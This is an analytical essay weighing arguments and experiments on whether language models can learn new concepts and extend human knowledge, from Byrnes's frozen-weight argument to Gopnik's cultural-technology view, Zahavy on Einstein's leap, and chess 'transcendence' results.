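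Byrnes then imagines a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that observes a deep Q-network playing the game Breakout, from its first random moves through a million rounds of learning. The transformer is rewarded only for predicting the next move. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it play. Byrnes expects it to imitate the deep Q-network well at any stage it has observed. But he predicts that it would not keep improving over the next ten million moves and become far better than the deep Q-network ever was. To do so, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes as it processes its input.

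An ideal imitator such as Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible computer program, could do this by eventually finding the deep Q algorithm itself and running it. A transformer can only settle on the weights that come closest to imitating it. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm does after millions of updates is to carry out the updates, and that a system that does so is no longer just imitating.

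Part of this is established. The imitator's weights are fixed by assumption, and it can perform only a limited number of dependent steps each time it processes its input. Byrnes cites 2022 work by von Oswald and colleagues on how a transformer can imitate a few weight updates in its activations. A commenter added that the number it can imitate in one pass grows only in proportion to its number of layers, so a network with a hundred layers could imitate on the order of a hundred updates, not a million. However, the claim that no transformer could learn a procedure that needs less computation and gives similar results is a prediction.

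Byrnes accepts one exception. If programmers wrote a family of learning algorithms with adjustable settings, imitation could in principle find the settings that best matched a particular learner. His objection therefore applies to imitators with frozen weights, and imitation might still help tune a system that can already update itself.

Some researchers say they have trained imitators that learn. Laskin and colleagues reported in 2022 that a transformer trained on the histories of game-playing programs could improve at new tasks with its weights fixed. Byrnes suspects that such systems have learned what their teachers knew rather than how to learn. He compares them to someone who watches a friend spend an hour finding a video-game boss's weak point, then beats the boss in five minutes. A commenter cited a graph from a later paper in which the imitator appeared to overtake its teacher. Byrnes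 guessed that the graph showed only the start of the teacher's training and that the imitator had also been trained on the rest. The commenter agreed that the graph did not show what they had thought.

Byrnes proposes a fairer test, in which researchers train the imitator on data that ends while the teacher is still improving, then see whether the imitator improves past that point. In a very simple version, another commenter trained a small network to imitate a strategy for choosing among slot machines over 50 turns, and reported that the network kept learning until turn 100. But that strategy only has to track how often each machine has been tried and how well it has paid, so the result is weak evidence about whether an imitator could learn a new science. Byrnes's dismissal of the whole field is premature, since by his own account he had read only three of its papers.

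### A model that has never seen linear algebra

In Byrnes's best-known thought experiment, a language model is trained on text that contains no linear algebra. Its developers then put several linear algebra textbooks in its input and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail to answer them or extend the subject, even if the input also included Cayley's notes.

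He quotes a textbook's statement that if a row operation turns a matrix M into M′, then multiplying M by an "elementary matrix" E also gives M′. For example, let M have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Subtracting three times the first row from the second gives M′, with rows (1, 2) and (0, −2). Multiplying M by the matrix E with rows (1, 0) and (−3, 1) gives the same result. The statement is simple for anyone who knows what matrices and row operations are and how to multiply matrices, but for anyone else it connects one meaningless term to another.

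Byrnes argues that the student in his example can build on what she learns mainly because studying changes her brain, and much less because of her notes. If she could send the notes back in time to herself before the course, her earlier self would still need weeks of study to understand them. Similarly, an adult from 30,000 BC with a database of a thousand modern textbooks would have to spend years learning about optics before starting to design a laser sensor.

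However, the quoted sentence comes from well into the subject, and a good textbook starts with things its readers already know. A model trained without linear algebra could still have learned about tables, multiplication and simultaneous equations. *Nothing from Something* (2026) offers a little evidence that ordinary language can help with new mathematics. Small models similar to GPT-2, an early language model, learned new mathematical concepts faster after pretraining on language. The paper does not settle whether words like "nothing" helped them with zero.

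When Byrnes made his prediction, he knew of nobody who had run the experiment, so he offered indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data. Some people doing very original work say that models get confused and fall back on familiar concepts. Models also struggle with large private codebases unlike anything on the internet. This evidence fits his view but doesn't strongly support it. Companies would pay for training data under almost any theory of how models work, and models may struggle with a large codebase simply because it is long.

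Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) have since come close to running this experiment in *LittleLearner*, using school mathematics instead of linear algebra. They filtered a large collection of educational web pages to remove almost everything taught above Grade 5 in American schools (about age 11). They trained a model with 5 billion weights on the remaining 88 billion tokens, and a second model of the same size on unfiltered text. The restricted model did about as well as the unrestricted one on mathematics up to Grade 5, but much worse beyond it. It solved fewer than half as many Grade 8 problems, even when each model had 1,024 attempts at every problem.

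The researchers then tried to teach the restricted model through its input. Three worked examples for each type of problem helped slightly with material up to Grade 5 and not at all beyond it, and written explanations made no difference to its answers. Byrnes would expect this, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that learning from the input may be weaker in a model this small than in the largest models. The model may also be bad at using explanations in general, whether or not the concepts are new. Reinforcement learning on harder questions also brought only modest gains beyond Grade 5. Since that training does change the weights, frozen weights can't be the only reason the model struggled.

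Larger models can learn some unfamiliar systems from their input. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write or collect 500 sets of material that models were unlikely to have seen, including the laws of a fictional country and new programming languages. They set 1,899 tasks based on it. Ten leading models from late 2025, since superseded, solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. Most scored below 15 per cent on invented mathematical systems, the closest to Byrnes's case. Without the material, the success rate was under 1 per cent, so almost every success depended on something in the input.

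The low scores partly reflect strict marking. Each task had 16.6 requirements on average, and a model had to meet all of them to solve it. A model that met each requirement 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. These models could therefore learn much from unfamiliar text, though not reliably. But most of the tasks require a model to apply a system that someone else has worked out, whereas Byrnes's model has to extend one.

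Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that a model trained only on text from before 1931 has also written working computer programs after seeing other programs in its input. In one successful example, the input contained a function that encoded a message, and the model wrote a function to decode it, which differed mainly in subtracting five instead of adding five.

### How far information can travel in one pass

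Byrnes explains his prediction by how a transformer processes text. The network has a stack of perhaps a hundred layers, and one run through them is called a forward pass. Each layer computes a new representation of every token from the previous layer's representations of that token and the tokens before it. Information about the 12th token at layer 7 can therefore affect the 72nd token at layer 8 or above, but never at layer 4. This means that a chain of dependent steps in one pass can't be longer than the number of layers, however long the textbook is.

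The network can work on many parts of the book in parallel, but Byrnes argues that some ideas have to be understood in order. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix M is a non-zero vector v for which Mv = λv for some number λ. A reader who doesn't know how to multiply a vector by a matrix can't understand that definition. Byrnes thinks linear algebra has too many such dependencies for a model to work through in one pass.

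A model can send a result from its top layer back to its bottom layer only by writing it as a token, which the bottom layer receives on the next pass. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, one token can carry at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 17. The top layer's representation may contain thousands of numbers, so most of its detail never reaches the bottom layer.

The limit of 17 bits per token matters more for some tasks than others. Writing out a million network weights at 16 bits each would take nearly a million tokens, so a transformer could not realistically simulate a deep Q-network by writing out its weights after every update. But a textbook of 300,000 tokens can carry up to about five million bits, and people learn linear algebra from books of roughly that length. The limit therefore doesn't rule out learning linear algebra from text, though whether the model can understand the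 text is a harder question.

One critic in the comments argued that stored activations could serve the same purpose as updated weights. Software that runs language models usually stores the activations for earlier tokens and reuses them when processing later ones. If a model wrote a clear explanation of what a matrix is, the activations at the final full stop might contain a compact representation of the concept, which the model could look up when needed. Byrnes replied that the bottom layer still has to start from scratch. He is right that storing activations adds no depth. The network would get the same numbers by processing the whole text again, so storage saves time but doesn't allow any extra steps.

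Writing lets a model take extra steps. A model with a hundred layers that writes 10,000 tokens can in principle run a chain of dependent steps up to a million layers long, although the chain has to pass through a 17-bit bottleneck between one token and the next. Byrnes accepts that a model could carry out any computation this way, much as a clerk could follow instructions without understanding them. But he regards the model's notes as an extension of the textbook. If the model can't understand the textbook in one pass, he argues, it can't understand its notes either, or write useful ones. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra.

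That claim is the most doubtful part of his argument, because it covers every possible text and every model of this type, and he supports it with intuition rather than proof. A short definition can save a reader from repeating a long chain of reasoning. Once a model has written down that each entry in a product comes from multiplying a row by a column term by term and adding the results, it can multiply the matrix M above by itself in simple steps, one entry at a time, starting with 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. Byrnes could answer that extending linear algebra would also require the model to see which calculations are worth doing, which is different from following a rule.

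His critics suggest that reinforcement learning could teach models to write notes they can use. A model could try several explanations, find analogies that suit its own early layers, and notice when an explanation isn't helping. The critic who proposed this admitted that current models are bad at it and that reinforcement learning would be an inefficient way to teach it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests rewarding a model for notes that improve its performance on later tasks, with a penalty for length. Some of those tasks would be unrelated to the notes, to teach the model when to ignore them. The author had not tried this. *From Context to Skills* (2026) describes a related method in which a model writes itself a short file of skills for unfamiliar material, without changing its weights or receiving outside feedback.

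Some evidence suggests that models can improve from experience without changing their weights. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which measures progress over six sequences of about 50 tasks each, lists gains for its leading systems. The highest-ranked is a version of Claude that uses in-context learning. However, each sequence is far shorter than a career. Reasoning at greater length does not always help much either. When Dou and colleagues raised GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high, its score rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent.

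Another commenter questioned whether the weights need to contain the understanding. They could instead contain a general rule for learning, while the activations hold what the model has learned so far. The human brain may be similar, since its connections change with experience while the rules for changing them stay much the same. Byrnes agrees that a network with a very large internal memory could work this way in principle. He believes that training could not find such a rule in practice and that running it would be many orders of magnitude slower, but he gave few reasons. His critics also have no working example of a model learning something as large as a science this way.

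### What Byrnes leaves open

Byrnes warns against concluding that language models are stupid or can't lead to superintelligence. He suggests that models might reproduce what a sealed community of human geniuses could do in one minute, because people can't learn much in that time either. He doubts that models could reproduce what the community could do in a hundred years. His doubts extend beyond base models, since he also holds that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can't teach a network with frozen weights to learn continually. That claim doesn't follow from the argument about imitation.

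He expects someone will eventually invent real continual learning, using a program that updates weights. By his definition, a system that repeatedly trained a model on its own output would already count, whether or not it worked well. He doubts that a closed group of models could get useful new concepts into their own weights this way. When a reader cited a new theorem-proving system as a reason for optimism, he pointed out that it relied on Lean for checking and said time would tell.

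*What are the real problems of continual learning?* presents a more hopeful view of updating weights. Neural networks used to lose old skills when researchers trained them on new ones, but large pretrained models forget much less. Like Byrnes, the essay describes models as weak at cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next easier, as it does for a mathematician who already knows hundreds of concepts. It suggests that some combination of notes, retrieval and occasional retraining might be enough, but a more fundamental change may be needed. It also argues that a model could have new insights in a field without being able to learn continually.

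Byrnes could accept that, since a model can combine existing concepts in new ways. When a commenter pointed out that models already complete programming tasks that take people eight hours, including in unfamiliar code, he replied that this needn't involve any learning. The models' training data included at least two billion lines of code, which he estimated would take a person a hundred years to read, day and night. He argued that someone with that experience could do the tasks without learning anything new. But he could explain almost any success this way, unless researchers know exactly what was in a model's training data.

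## The view that language models pass on culture but do not extend it

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares language models with writing, print and libraries, which help people use what other people know. She thinks it is a mistake to treat a model as a mind and ask how clever it is. A good library makes its readers far better informed, but people don't expect the library itself to make discoveries. Two other critics expect similar limits for different reasons. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks models lack the physical experience from which new scientific principles come. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks training rewards models for giving expected answers.

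### Models as libraries and markets

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* that cultural progress requires both imitation, which passes skills from person to person, and innovation, which produces new skills through contact with a changing world. They consider language models excellent tools for imitation but think people still have to do the innovating.

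Their main reason is that children can correct their beliefs by testing them against the world, but models can't. A girl who thinks a switch works the lamp can flick it and see whether she is right. Pretraining has no such step, because its loss doesn't measure truth. Faithful copying can even make the truth harder to find. Children often copy every step of a demonstration, including steps that do nothing, and so preserve a procedure that they don't understand and can't adapt.

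Yiu and colleagues accept that imitation can produce some novelty. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. Yiu and colleagues call this interpolation, but if the ladder is taller than any in the data, the inference is extrapolation in the ordinary sense. Their distinction between imitation and innovation is therefore a matter of degree.

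Gopnik developed the view with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) adds markets and bureaucracies to the list of comparisons. The price of a product sums up a lot of detail about how people make it and who wants it, so buyers don't need to know that detail. Models similarly condense a large body of text into something people can use. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on letters by thousands of earlier applicants, and on the judgement of the workers who rated the chatbot's answers. Farrell and colleagues don't expect larger models to turn into intelligent agents. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) calls it a category error to see models as agents in the making.

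The comparison with markets supports a weaker conclusion than the comparison with libraries does. A market produces information that none of its traders had beforehand, such as the price of wheat. Farrell and colleagues accept this and suggest that models could help scientists find connections between fields that no one person could see, so their view allows for new results. But they deny that language models can do what people and other animals do, which is to act on the world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals.

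### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Yiu and colleagues tested the view with problems in which the usual tool is missing. In one problem, the task is to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot has a round base to trace. In a second version, participants choose the object that goes best with a compass, and the right answer is the ruler. The researchers gave both versions to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. They gave the models each problem six times, once for each order of the three options.

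| | Matching an object to the usual tool (% correct) | Choosing a substitute (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

All five models did worse at choosing substitutes than at matching, whereas adults did better at choosing substitutes. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough to invent new uses for tools. But Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) point out in *Reasoning about Affordances* that GPT-4 scored closer to the children than the children did to the adults, and that nobody concluded from the children's lower scores that children can't innovate.

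Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems, each with four objects to choose from, two of them tempting but wrong. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 12 to 14 percentage points below people when told to name only its choice. When told to assess each object first, it scored 85 per cent, less than one point below people. In a second experiment, with 296 adults in three groups, the 101 who saw the problems in their original form scored 88.2 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 86.0 per cent when it assessed each object first. GPT-4o fell further behind when there were nine objects, scoring 71.0 per cent against people's 79.1 per cent, but the researchers did not ask it to assess each object in that test.

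GPT-4o always chose a wig to sweep a floor without a broom, while the older GPT-3.5 never did, giving the reason that a wig is not a cleaning tool. Both models did very badly on the problem of cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife. Four out of five people chose the ruler, but the models usually chose the peeler, on the grounds that the ruler was too blunt. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to learn what a thin, hard edge does to soft food without handling such things. This is plausible, but the evidence is one problem out of 20, and the models are now old.

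The 2023 scores are therefore evidence about the models of that year. They also don't measure invention very directly, because the experimenters had already put the teapot on the list, so neither the children nor the models had to think of it.

### Working out how a machine works

Yiu and colleagues also describe experiments with a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes any one blicket is enough to start it, and sometimes it needs a combination. Children as young as four experimented freely and worked out which blocks were blickets. The researchers then described the children's tests and results in words to several language models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, and the models failed to infer the general rule.

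The comparison was not quite fair, because the children had chosen their own tests and the models had not. Choosing the tests makes a large difference to people too. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, which Gopnik co-wrote, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) had adults investigate a similar machine with four objects. When the machine needed two objects together, 69 per cent of those who ran their own tests identified the right pair, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched someone else's tests. Of those who proposed tests but saw only the results of someone else's, 12 per cent succeeded.

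Samiei and colleagues also let the models run their own tests. They called the special objects "nexioms" so that knowledge of the published blicket studies would help the models less. With 16 possible sets of nexioms and two possible rules, there were 32 hypotheses. The researchers scored each test by the information it gave, log₂(N before / N after), where N is the number of hypotheses still possible. A test that cut the 32 hypotheses to 16 gave one bit, and narrowing them to one took five bits.

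GPT-5, a model from 2025, found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials when the machine needed both nexioms, and in all 24 when either was enough. Among the adults, 34 of 51 succeeded with the first kind of machine and 48 of 51 with the second. Other models were much weaker, and one succeeded in only one trial with the first kind of machine. Samiei and colleagues stress that models still lag behind the top human performers, whom they define as people who got everything right. No model could have beaten those people on accuracy, but they did need fewer tests, about 8.5 on average compared with 10.4 in GPT-5's successful trials.

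This is strong evidence against the claim that a text-trained model can't work out a new causal rule by experiment. It doesn't show that models match children, because no children took part, and adults are worse than young children at some versions of the task. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which language agents tended, like adults, to assume that any single blicket is enough to activate the machine.

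Models also seem to do worse when the possible explanations are less tidy. *CausalGame* (2026) reports that no tested agent reasoned reliably about causes in a set of interactive games. In one game, the agent has to work out how to design drones but sees only those that survive, which can easily mislead it. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents had to diagnose and repair simulated biological networks. Some agents fixed a network without being able to explain the fault, and they could collect the evidence they needed without drawing the right conclusion.

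### Einstein's jump

Designing tests for a machine with 32 possible explanations is very different from inventing an explanation nobody has thought of. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that models can't invent such explanations. He starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction, which combine a rule, a case and a result in different ways.

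Suppose the rule is that rain makes the street wet, the case is that it rained last night, and the result is that the street is wet. *Deduction* goes from the rule and the case to the result, and is the only one of the three that guarantees a true conclusion. *Induction* goes from many rainy nights and wet streets to the rule. *Abduction* goes from a surprising result to a possible explanation, which may be a case, such as rain in the night, or an entirely new rule. The explanation can easily be wrong, since a street-cleaning lorry may have wet the street instead.

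Zahavy holds that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but can't perform the abduction that produces a new scientific theory. He bases his account of discovery on a diagram by Einstein, which *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) dates to a 1952 letter. In the diagram, a scientist jumps from experience to axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory, and then deduces consequences from them.

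Zahavy's test case is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In Newton's theory, the force of gravity on a body is m_g g, where m_g is its gravitational mass, and its acceleration a depends on its inertial mass m_i, so that

a = (m_g / m_i) g.

All bodies fall at the same rate only if gravitational mass equals inertial mass. Experiments had shown that the two were equal to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory gave no reason why. The theory also made excellent predictions, and its one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, so Zahavy rules out induction as the way Einstein reached his theory. He also rules out deduction, because deduction starts from premises and Einstein's new principle was itself a premise.

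In 1907 Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a sealed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor rises to meet both at once, just as if they had fallen. Einstein proposed that acceleration and gravity are indistinguishable inside the box, an idea called the equivalence principle. This principle explains why inertial and gravitational mass are equal.

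Einstein needed eight more years to turn this principle into a theory. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them, wrongly believing that they didn't reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. He reached the final version in November 1915:

R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κT_ik,

where the left side describes the curvature of space and time and the right side describes the matter and energy in it. Zahavy concedes that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive this. It might even find the mistake of 1913 by dropping assumptions systematically until the equations worked.

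The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains Zahavy's distinction between two levels of abduction. A doctor who matches a patient's symptoms to a disease chooses among known explanations, and Zahavy accepts that models can do this. Einstein had to invent an explanation that had no verbal template. Zahavy calls this manipulative abduction, in which the thinker reaches a hypothesis by acting on an imagined situation.

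Zahavy's own account of the history casts doubt on the idea that Einstein had no verbal template. Einstein was writing a review of relativity, which then covered only steady motion, and wanted to extend the theory to accelerated motion. The physicist Ernst Mach's work had persuaded him that steady motion deserved no special status. The scientific literature has familiar examples of removing a restriction from a successful principle, and physicists could state the equivalence principle in words they already used. Choosing that extension still took exceptional judgement, but whether it took something language can't supply is less clear.

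*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests a small part of the kind of jump Einstein made. Several models could abandon their usual answer when the stated constraints ruled it out. Unlike Einstein, though, they did not have to find the constraints themselves, because the experimenters supplied them.

### Whether a jump needs a body

Zahavy's solution is to give AI systems world models, which simulate how an environment changes. He thinks video generators are inadequate, since they show an apple falling only because apples usually fall in their training videos. He prefers systems such as Google DeepMind's Genie, which let an agent act inside the simulated world. If future versions obeyed consistent physics, an agent could cut a lift's cable and see what happened to the passengers.

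However, this would probably not have produced general relativity. Newton's theory already predicts that objects in an accelerating box fall together, so a simulation built on it would show only what is already in the equations. Einstein went further and assumed that the equivalence also holds for light. In a lift three metres wide on Earth, a horizontal beam drops by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres as it crosses, less than the width of a proton. No simulator could learn this from ordinary video, and if its programmers had included the effect, it would already contain the answer.

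Zahavy also relies on Einstein's account of his own thinking, in which words seemed to play no part. The account is good evidence that Einstein experienced his thinking as images, but poor evidence about what made it work, because people can't observe most of what their brains do. Years of reading about physics may also have shaped the images. In Gjerde and colleagues' study, 65 per cent of people reported solving the tool problems by visualizing them, yet GPT-4o did almost as well by writing about the objects' properties. Even if Einstein needed physical imagination, another thinker might reach the same principle without it.

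In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Balani and Panda (2026) cite critics who make this point about general relativity and add an example of their own. In 1900 Max Planck explained the light given off by hot objects by assuming that energy comes in packets of size E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. He didn't need to imagine a physical sensation to do this. Balani and Panda think models instead lack a physical mechanism that gives their errors consequences serious enough to force them to revise their ideas.

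The argument that models need a body is weakest in mathematics, and Zahavy says his remedy is meant for the physical sciences. He argues that mathematicians also need to make the jump, but that they start from the abstract world of formal systems. Much of that world is already written down. Cayley, for example, gave matrices their own algebra by working with written tables and rules for combining them, both of which a model can read. Experience may suggest other concepts, as debt may have suggested negative numbers, but a model can also read about debt. Lack of sensory experience is therefore not an obvious barrier to new mathematical concepts.

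*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that none of induction, deduction and abduction can explain on its own where new mathematical content comes from. AI systems have solved open problems, but this doesn't show that they can produce new concepts, because a proof can be new without introducing one.

### Students who give the expected answer

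Wolf, in *The Einstein AI model* (2025), attributes the problem to what developers reward. He was an excellent student who could guess what his examiners wanted, and he was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher. He thinks AI companies are training models to be the same kind of student. They test models on hard questions with known answers and design their products to be obliging assistants. He expects this to produce "a country of yes-men on servers" and wants models that challenge what the textbooks say.

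Wolf told Fortune (2025) that in discovery and art, people usually want the most interesting output, not the most likely one. He applies this view even to AlphaGo's "move 37", a move in the board game Go that many people cite as a sign of machine creativity. He considers it a brilliant solution to a problem the rules had already defined, and thinks that matching Einstein's achievement would mean inventing a game as good as Go.

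Wolf overstated how models fall short. He wrote that they had not generated any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but Masley's calculation about avocado toast and Union Station does that. As a more serious example, *The Socratic PAUSE* notes that AI systems such as Co-Scientist have generated hypotheses and that laboratories later confirmed some of their predictions. These results are new, but Wolf is mainly concerned with ideas that overturn a field.

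Questioning is also less decisive than Wolf suggests. He presents Copernicus as defying everything in his "training dataset", but Aristarchus of Samos had proposed some 1,800 years earlier that the Earth goes round the Sun. Copernicus's achievement was to take the idea seriously and work it out in detail. A model could easily write a thousand questions that begin "What if everyone is wrong about", but nearly all of them would be worthless. Picking the one that deserves ten years of work is a rarer skill, close to what Byrnes calls discernment.

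### Current models or any model trained on text

None of these critics shows that a system trained on text could never extend culture. Wolf's forecast is explicitly about current trends, and it could turn out wrong if the rewards change. Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of the jump, but his conclusion covers only current models. Farrell and colleagues say that more data and computing power won't turn today's designs into agents, but they see no reason in principle why a future artificial system couldn't seek the truth as people do.

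Wolf proposes testing whether a model asks the right questions about a recent discovery that it hasn't read about. Others have proposed similar tests with older science. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested giving an AI system only the knowledge available before 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, according to *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026). But Einstein had his happy thought in 1907 and wrote about it before 1911, so the system could read about the jump that matters most to Zahavy.

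Gopnik's argument is strongest when applied to a base model. An agent that runs a program and sees it crash gets a correction from outside its training text. Yiu and colleagues accepted in 2023 that systems that learn by acting come closer to truth-seeking, although the ones they tried on the blicket task were still very limited. In a later study with a machine like the one in that task, GPT-5 chose its own tests, ruled out hypotheses and had a higher overall success rate than the adults. But its weights stayed fixed, so it keeps nothing it learned about the machine unless someone saves its notes.

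## The view that predicting human text does not cap a model at human ability

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued that learning to predict human text does not limit a model to human ability. During pretraining, a network has to predict what a particular writer put next, and this can take more skill than the writing did. Gopnik and her colleagues instead describe what language models do as imitation, which suggests that a model can at best become as good as the people it imitates. Since Yudkowsky's essay, researchers have trained models that outperform everyone who produced their training data, and models that can state facts found in none of their training documents.

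### Predicting a text and writing one

Yudkowsky imagines a web page where each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Anyone can write the line "8633, 89, 97" by choosing two primes and multiplying them. A network that reads from left to right gets 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest of the line. If it can't, and guesses evenly among the 21 two-digit primes, its loss on the first factor is ln 21, or about 3.04 (treating each prime as one token). If it can, its loss is close to zero. Pretraining therefore rewards an ability that the writer of the list didn't need.

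Some ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. Scientists run an experiment and write down the results, but the network has to predict those results before it sees them. This weakens one of Gopnik's arguments. The loss has no term for truth, but the training text contains many records of people flicking a switch to see whether the lamp comes on. A network that predicts those records well has learned something about lamps, although it still can't choose which switches people try.

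Yudkowsky also points out that predicting a mistake is different from being prone to it. He compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to imitate that person's errors but needn't make them herself. But an actress playing a mediocre chess player will play mediocre chess, so even if a base model had superhuman abilities, its ordinary output might not show them.

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that training may not meet a demanding objective. Nobody knows a fast way to factor the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, so a network will probably keep failing on such lines however heavily training penalises it. One commenter saw no reason to think that networks of a realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, could become such good predictors. Yudkowsky notes that GPT-4 has to predict in perhaps 200 steps what a person may have spent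 days composing. He uses this to show how hard the task is, but it is also a reason to expect failure, as in Byrnes's argument about layers.

Yudkowsky went further and called it a mathematical truth that the models' task is harder than being a human. A commenter replied that human brains also make predictions, such as what light will reach the retina, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard as predicting text perfectly. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly describes the theory of predictive coding, in which the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input. Yudkowsky answered the commenter that he had only meant to rebut the claim that a model can't become smarter than the text it learns from. That narrower point is sound, because better predictions lower the loss even beyond human level. Experiments are needed to find out how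 far a real network gets.

Another commenter passed on an argument from the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a model may predict human text very well and still write badly at length, because each token it adds takes it a little further from anything a human wrote. For example, a model writing about a chess game might say that the queen has been captured when it hasn't, then treat the mistake as a fact and suggest nonsensical moves. Others replied that people make such mistakes too, and fix them when they notice.

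### Beating the players in the training data

Chess experiments have since provided some evidence on both questions. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, with 50 million weights each, on records of human games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The models learned to predict the moves as text, without being told the rules or shown a board. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

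The first two models reached ratings of about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the first. The third did no better than the players it learned from. The first two show what Zhang and colleagues call *transcendence*, in which a model earns a higher average reward than the best expert in its training data. They did this while building on their own earlier moves, so the drift LeCun described did not ruin their play over the length of a game.

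The models did this well only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a program favours the likeliest outputs when it draws from a model's predictions. If the model gives move y the probability p(y), the program chooses it with probability

p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(y′)^(1/T),

where T is the temperature and the sum is over all the possible moves y′. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they were. As T approaches zero, the program always chooses the likeliest move.

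Suppose many experts face a position with seven possible moves. Each expert chooses the best move 40 per cent of the time and each of the other six moves 10 per cent of the time. A model that imitates them exactly also chooses the best move 40 per cent of the time. At T = 0.5, the formula squares the probabilities, giving 0.16 for the best move and 0.01 for each of the others, so the model chooses the best move with probability 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.06), or about 73 per cent. As T approaches zero, this probability approaches 100 per cent.

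This fails when the experts share an error. Suppose instead that they choose the best move 30 per cent of the time, a tempting blunder 50 per cent of the time, and each of the five other moves 4 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature now makes the imitator worse than the experts:

| Temperature | Chance of the best move, scattered errors | Chance of the best move, shared error |
|---|---|---|
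| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 11% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature is necessary in their setting, where every expert is equally likely to supply the answer to any question. A perfect imitator of k experts learns the average of their probabilities,

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y | x),

where f_i(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. The imitator's expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, so it can't exceed the best of them. Lowering the temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote.

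The paper also proves that one noisy expert can be enough, if that expert knows the best move but sometimes plays at random. Having several experts matters more when they are good at different things. Suppose one player is perfect in openings and plays at random in endgames, while another plays at random in openings and is perfect in endgames. In an opening with seven possible moves, the first player always plays the best move and the second plays it one time in seven. Averaging the two gives the best move a probability of 57 per cent and each of the others about 7 per cent. The same happens in endgames, so at a very low temperature the imitator plays both phases perfectly.

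In the real games, most of the gain came from a few positions. According to Stockfish's estimates, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. The model also played Stockfish's top move 29.6 per cent of the time, up from 22.6 per cent. These results fit the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

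Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its data were less diverse. In common positions, players rated up to 1500 varied less in their choice of move than players rated up to 1000. A 1000-rated player may be roughly a 1500-rated player who makes more random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player may lack ideas that a 2000-rated player has. The comparison covers only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where few positions occur twice. All three results would also be consistent with the network being too small to play much above 1500.

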